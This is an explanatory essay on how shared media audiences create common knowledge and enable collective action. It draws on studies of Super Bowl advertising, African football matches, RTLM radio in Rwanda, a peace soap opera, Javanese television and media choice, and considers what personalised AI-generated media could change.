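Media can change behaviour by two routes, which *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* calls individual and social. By the individual route, a programme can persuade each person to accept a new norm. By the social route, it can let everybody know that others have heard about the norm, which makes it safer to follow. An article by CASBS, a research centre at Stanford University, describes a soap opera that seemed to have an effect only when villagers heard it over a loudspeaker or at a community meeting.

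### When joining in is worth the cost

Suppose two strangers each decide whether to join an action, such as a boycott. Joining costs 6 and pays 10 if the other person joins too. Staying out costs nothing and pays nothing. If p is the chance that the other person joins, then

expected gain from joining = 10p − 6

Joining is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.6. Suppose a television programme proposes the boycott, and all its viewers join but nobody else does. If 80% of people watched, a viewer can expect to gain 8 − 6 = 2 by joining. If 10% watched, the viewer can expect to lose 5. Even the Super Bowl's audience, about 37% of Americans in 2026, would be too small in this example. But many actions require less sacrifice than a boycott, and if joining meant giving up only 3, an audience of 37% would be enough.

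A large audience makes joint action possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each viewer expects the others to stay out, p is 0 and they all stay out, even if everybody watched. Viewers can also stay out because they underestimate the audience. If 80% of people watched but each viewer thinks only half did, the expected gain is 5 − 6 = −1, and nobody joins. A video could reach most of a country through personalised feeds and still leave viewers in this position, because none of them would know how many others had seen it.

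In large groups, a modest loss of audience can sharply reduce the chance that collective action succeeds. Suppose an action succeeds only if more than half of a group of 1,000 people join, and everyone who hears about it joins. If each person has an independent 55% chance of hearing about it, the action succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If that chance falls to 45%, the action succeeds less than 0.1% of the time.

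Who is in the audience matters as much as its size. A programme that only 8% of a country watches could still support a boycott in one town if 80% of the town's residents watched it. Chwe makes a similar point about friendships. News travels more slowly through a circle of friends who all know one another than through a loose network of acquaintances, but members of the circle are more likely to know what the others know. If each town watches its own programme, residents can still organise locally, though not nationally. If each person watches a programme nobody else sees, it can't help them organise at all.

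### Goods that people want because others have them

In Adler's model, a star is worth more to each fan because others follow the same star. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (2000), in *Solidarity in Consumption*, call things that gain value this way solidarity goods, and contrast them with exclusivity goods, such as a quiet beach, which lose value as more people use them. Markets often supply solidarity goods on their own, but people can have trouble settling on the same one, and Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think law might help. This is one argument for rules that keep major sporting events on free television.

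Chwe looked for evidence of such goods in the prices of television advertising. People may want a particular car, beer or brand of sneakers, to use Nyhan's (2005) examples, partly because others like it, so its maker should want viewers to know that many others saw the advertisement. Chwe found that the great majority of Super Bowl advertisements were for goods of this kind. The Macintosh, which Apple advertised during the 1984 game, is another, because a computer is more useful when others have the same system. As Chwe told Postrel in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, the Super Bowl is "the one thing that everyone watches, and everyone knows everyone else is watching".

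He found the same pattern on ordinary evenings. Advertisers paid more per viewer on popular programmes, and companies selling goods of this kind were more willing to pay the higher price. His analysis also accounted for viewers' demographics and for how many people a campaign reached over four weeks. But makers of beer and cars sell to much of the population, so they may value big audiences for that reason alone.

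Advertisers still pay a premium for a large shared audience. Dubach's *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad* compares an $8 million advertisement with other kinds of advertising. Based on Nielsen's figure of 125.6 million viewers, it costs about $64 per thousand, compared with $20 to $30 for ordinary prime-time television and $5 to $10 on TikTok. Part of the difference must come from the attention people give Super Bowl advertisements, which they rewatch and rank like entertainment. An article from Chicago Booth, a business school, suggests that the splitting of audiences has made the game more valuable, because companies now need one large event to tie together campaigns spread over many channels.

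### Newspapers and nations

Benedict Anderson argued in *Imagined Communities* (1983) that newspapers helped people think of themselves as members of a nation. Most members of a nation never meet, so each has to imagine the rest. Someone who opens a morning paper knows that thousands of strangers are reading the same pages at about the same time, and sees neighbours and fellow passengers holding copies. Chwe describes this as common knowledge creating a group, because each reader is aware of millions of other readers.

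The economist Christopher Coyne argues that cinema and other media spread common knowledge in Germany and Japan after the Second World War, which helped citizens work together on reconstruction.

Both arguments are hard to test because much else was changing at the same time. Newspapers spread along with schools, railways and conscript armies, any of which could have strengthened people's sense of national identity. Stronger evidence comes from cases where chance determined who was exposed to a broadcast or a shared event, and when.

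### Football and national identity

In much of Africa, a national team match is one of the few events that people from every ethnic group follow together. *Building Nations through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2020) used the Afrobarometer surveys, which ask people whether they identify more with their ethnic group or their nation. Among about 37,000 people whom interviewers happened to reach within 15 days of an official match, it compared those interviewed before the match with those interviewed after it in the same country.

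People interviewed after a victory were 29% less likely to put their ethnic group first and 30% more likely to trust other ethnic groups (Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante, 2024, *Correction to "Building Nations through Shared Experiences"*). The first figure was originally 37%, but the researchers found that their data had the wrong date for one match and the wrong score for another. The second figure did not change. The share of people who put ethnicity first fell by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 14% to 10%, and the share who trusted other ethnic groups rose by 14 points.

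The result seems to depend on the match itself as well as its audience. Victories over a rival country had a larger effect, while victories in friendly matches had no clear effect. Estimates for draws and defeats were smaller than for victories but very uncertain, and in the corrected data the gap between victories and draws is less clear than it first appeared.

People interviewed after a victory were about 17 percentage points more likely to live in the countryside than those interviewed before one. The main estimates adjust for individual characteristics, but with a gap that large, the groups may also have differed in other ways.

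The researchers also studied violence by comparing countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with those that narrowly failed, close cases where luck plays a large part. Over the following 25 weeks, countries that qualified had about 8% fewer conflict events in the corrected data, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 14%. When the researchers modelled the number of events directly instead of its logarithm, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

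Neither comparison isolates the effect of watching together. Nobody recorded who saw the matches, and a winning team with players from several ethnic groups may change attitudes by its example. The results are good evidence that a shared national success can reduce ethnic division for a few weeks, but weaker evidence that any widely watched programme would do the same.

### Radio before and after the Rwandan genocide

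Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) began broadcasting in July 1993 and quickly became the most popular station in Rwanda. During the genocide of 1994, which killed between half a million and a million people, it called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. It also made clear to its Hutu listeners that the government would not punish them for taking part.

Rwanda's hills block radio signals, so whether a village could hear RTLM, a station that called for killing, was largely an accident of terrain. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, calculated the reception in each village and compared it with the number of people prosecuted there for violence during the genocide. He estimates that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, roughly 10% of the total. A station that didn't call for killing had no such effect, so the cause was probably what RTLM broadcast.

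The station also affected villages that couldn't hear it. Militia violence rose in a village when more people in neighbouring villages had reception. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 16,000 militia members and accomplices to this spillover and 6,000 to direct reception. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this happened because the broadcasts won over a few influential people, who then recruited others face to face.

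These figures don't separate the effect of persuasion from that of coordination. Listeners who learned that the government backed the attacks could also assume their neighbours had heard the same thing, which would have made it easier to attack in groups. The study also measures where people could receive RTLM, not who listened, so it relies on reception being a good guide to listening.

Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija used radio for the opposite purpose. Its soap opera *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") is about two fictional communities that fall into violence, and a boy and a girl, one from each, who start a youth movement for peace. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports an experiment in which 480 people in 12 communities listened to the radio in groups for a year. Paluck matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each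 pair to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about health.

The beliefs of people who listened to *New Dawn* barely changed. For example, they were no more likely than the others to think that bystanders share responsibility for violence. But they had different ideas about how people should behave. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group had about a 40% chance after a year of the programme. Listeners were also more likely to think people should speak up when they disagree.

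The clearest sign of change was in what people said in front of their neighbours. In private interviews, both groups of listeners agreed equally that there was mistrust in their community. In group discussions, 39% of comments on the subject from people who had heard the health programme denied any mistrust, compared with 7% from *New Dawn* listeners. The drama seems to have made it easier for people to say in public what they already thought in private.

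Chwe's theory would predict this, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Everyone listened in groups, so the results can't show whether *New Dawn* would have worked on people who listened alone. Paluck also assigned whole communities, and calculations based on only 12 of them tend to overstate how certain the results are.

### Television in Javanese villages

Broadcasting can also weaken ties between neighbours. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) studied more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains determine how many television channels people can receive. For each extra channel, villagers spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, split equally between the two.

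Javanese villages have an average of 179 social groups each, including religious study groups, savings clubs and neighbourhood associations. Each extra television channel was associated with about 7% fewer groups, or roughly 13 fewer in an average village. Adults also took part in about 4% fewer kinds of activity and said they trusted other people less.

Olken tested this using the spread of private television across Indonesia after 1993. Until then, places outside the capital had only the state channel. Afterwards, some areas could receive more new channels than others. Each additional channel reduced the chance that a person took part in any social organisation by 2.4 percentage points. The method compares changes over time, so lasting differences between villages can't explain the result.

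The loss of social life didn't make village government measurably worse. Olken had data on a road that each village was building with public money. Where television reception was better, fewer people attended the meetings overseeing the work, but just as many spoke at them, and officials stole no more of the money. Perhaps the people who stayed at home had seldom spoken at meetings anyway.

These results complicate the case for shared media. An additional channel gives people in distant villages more programmes in common, but it also leaves neighbours with fewer occasions to meet. National ties can therefore strengthen while local ties weaken, and measuring audience overlap would not show this.

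### More channels and unequal knowledge

When television offered little choice, many people saw the news because it was on. American networks broadcast it in the early evening and again late at night, and viewers who had turned on the television for entertainment often left it on. Prior (2005), in *News vs. Entertainment*, argues that cable television and the internet ended this habit, because people who disliked news could avoid it and people who liked it could watch more.

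He surveyed 2,358 Americans in 2002 and interviewed 1,650 of them again a year later. Participants chose their favourites from ten kinds of programme, including news, and answered questions about politics. Among people with neither cable nor internet access at home, liking news made little difference to what they knew about politics a year later. Among those with both, people who liked news best knew about 27% more than those who disliked it. The gap between the most and least educated was only about 9%.

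Voting followed a similar pattern.

| Preference | Predicted chance of voting without cable or internet | With both |
|---|---|---|
| News among the top three kinds of programme | 65% | 82% |
| Indifferent to news, or dislikes it | 69% | 64% |

Gains in political knowledge among people who like news can offset losses among those who don't. Prior uses this to explain why Americans' average political knowledge hardly changed while the supply of news grew enormously. He didn't assign cable at random, but he controlled for what people knew at the first interview, which makes it less likely that his findings only reflect well-informed people buying cable earlier.

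The pattern doesn't seem to be general. *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps* (Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, 2021) covers 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015, when the share of people using the internet daily rose from 7% to more than 80%. Inequality in political knowledge did not increase in most of them.

Haugsgjerd and colleagues think people use far less of the available choice than Prior's argument assumes. Most rely on a few familiar outlets, a few websites attract most of the attention, and social media shows news to people who weren't looking for it. Prior's work shows that greater choice can divide people by interest, but his surveys ended in 2003, before social media was widespread. The later data suggest that habits and feeds can prevent much of that division, so its size probably depends on how services are designed.

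### The case for fragmentation

A single shared programme suits some viewers' tastes better than others'. Suppose 70% of viewers prefer drama and 30% prefer comedy. Each viewer gets 10 points of enjoyment from their preferred kind, 4 from the other kind, and 12 from a programme a model makes for them alone. Each viewer also gets a bonus of s points multiplied by the share of the population that watched the same programme. The average bonus is s times the audience overlap.

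| What people watch | Audience overlap | Average enjoyment if s = 2 | Average enjoyment if s = 5 | Drama fan if s = 5 | Comedy fan if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone watches one drama | 1 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 15 | 9 |
| Each group watches its own programme | 0.58 | 11.2 | 12.9 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Everyone watches a personal programme | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If company matters little (s = 2), people are best off with personal programmes. If it matters a lot (s = 5), one drama for everybody gives the highest average, but the comedy fans would be better off with either alternative. The numbers are invented, but the same conflict arises wherever a minority has to watch what the majority likes, whether the groups differ in taste, language or religion.

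The other main argument for fragmentation is that it limits the power of a few broadcasters. RTLM was dangerous partly because radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. A station like it would probably reach fewer people in a country with many popular sources, though the spillovers in Rwanda show that a broadcast can do great harm without reaching everyone.

Yet fragmentation also makes it harder to organise against people in power. Chwe notes that censors usually treat public communication most harshly, which makes sense if governments fear what people will do once they know that others share their views. Activists want big audiences because that shared knowledge can help people act together. In 1993, campaigners against domestic violence persuaded the American network NBC to give them airtime during the Super Bowl.

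Power can stay concentrated even when audiences are fragmented. If one company's model makes a different programme for everybody, the company could still slant every programme in the same direction. The slant might persuade many people, although they couldn't tell from their own programmes whether their neighbours agreed. It would also be harder to detect than a slant in a shared broadcast. Researchers could analyse recordings of RTLM, and an international tribunal could convict its founders for what the station had broadcast. With personal programmes, one person's recording would not show what anybody else had heard.

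### From broadcasting to machine-made media

None of these field studies involved generative AI. Olken's result probably carries over best, because time in front of a screen is time away from a village meeting, whoever made the programme. Personal media might harm social life more than television did, since neighbours who stay at home watching television can at least discuss what they saw. But Olken's estimate rests on differences of roughly 14 minutes a day for each channel, and it may not hold for changes of several hours, or for people in cities who belong to few local groups.

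Football's effect depends on a real contest with an uncertain result, which a model can't supply. AI-generated clips may even help people share the event by spreading jokes and highlights. But personalised entertainment could draw viewers away from the match itself. Sport has held its audience better than drama so far, so this risk seems greater for the series and songs that people could replace with something made to order.

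Whether the lesson of *New Dawn* applies to machine-made drama depends on how people listen to it. Listeners to *New Dawn* drew conclusions from its fictional characters about how Rwandans ought to behave. A model could write a similar story, and if a whole village heard it together, there is no obvious reason why it would not have a similar effect, provided listeners found the characters believable. But if each listener heard a different version, they would have less reason to think their neighbours had heard the same ideas.

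Chwe's theory concerns what audiences know about one another, so a machine-made work that becomes popular, as Tung Tung Tung Sahur did, can create common knowledge just as well as a human-made one.

Platforms could also restore some of the knowledge of what other people have seen, which personalised feeds remove. A view count shows that a video is popular, but not whether a viewer's neighbours or colleagues have seen it. A notice that twelve friends have watched it would be more useful. Such signals work only if people trust them, and bots can inflate the counts, as they do for AI-generated songs on streaming services.

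Researchers could test how much shared viewing matters by varying it while keeping the theme the same. They could randomly assign some schools to show all their pupils the same AI-generated serial and others to give each pupil a personal version of the same story. Half of the schools in each group would also tell pupils what their classmates had watched. Pairs of pupils would then play the game described earlier, in which joining costs 6 and pays 10 if the other person joins. If pupils who had all seen the same serial joined more often only when they knew their classmates had seen it too, common knowledge would be the likely cause. If they joined more often either way, the shared story itself would probably be enough.
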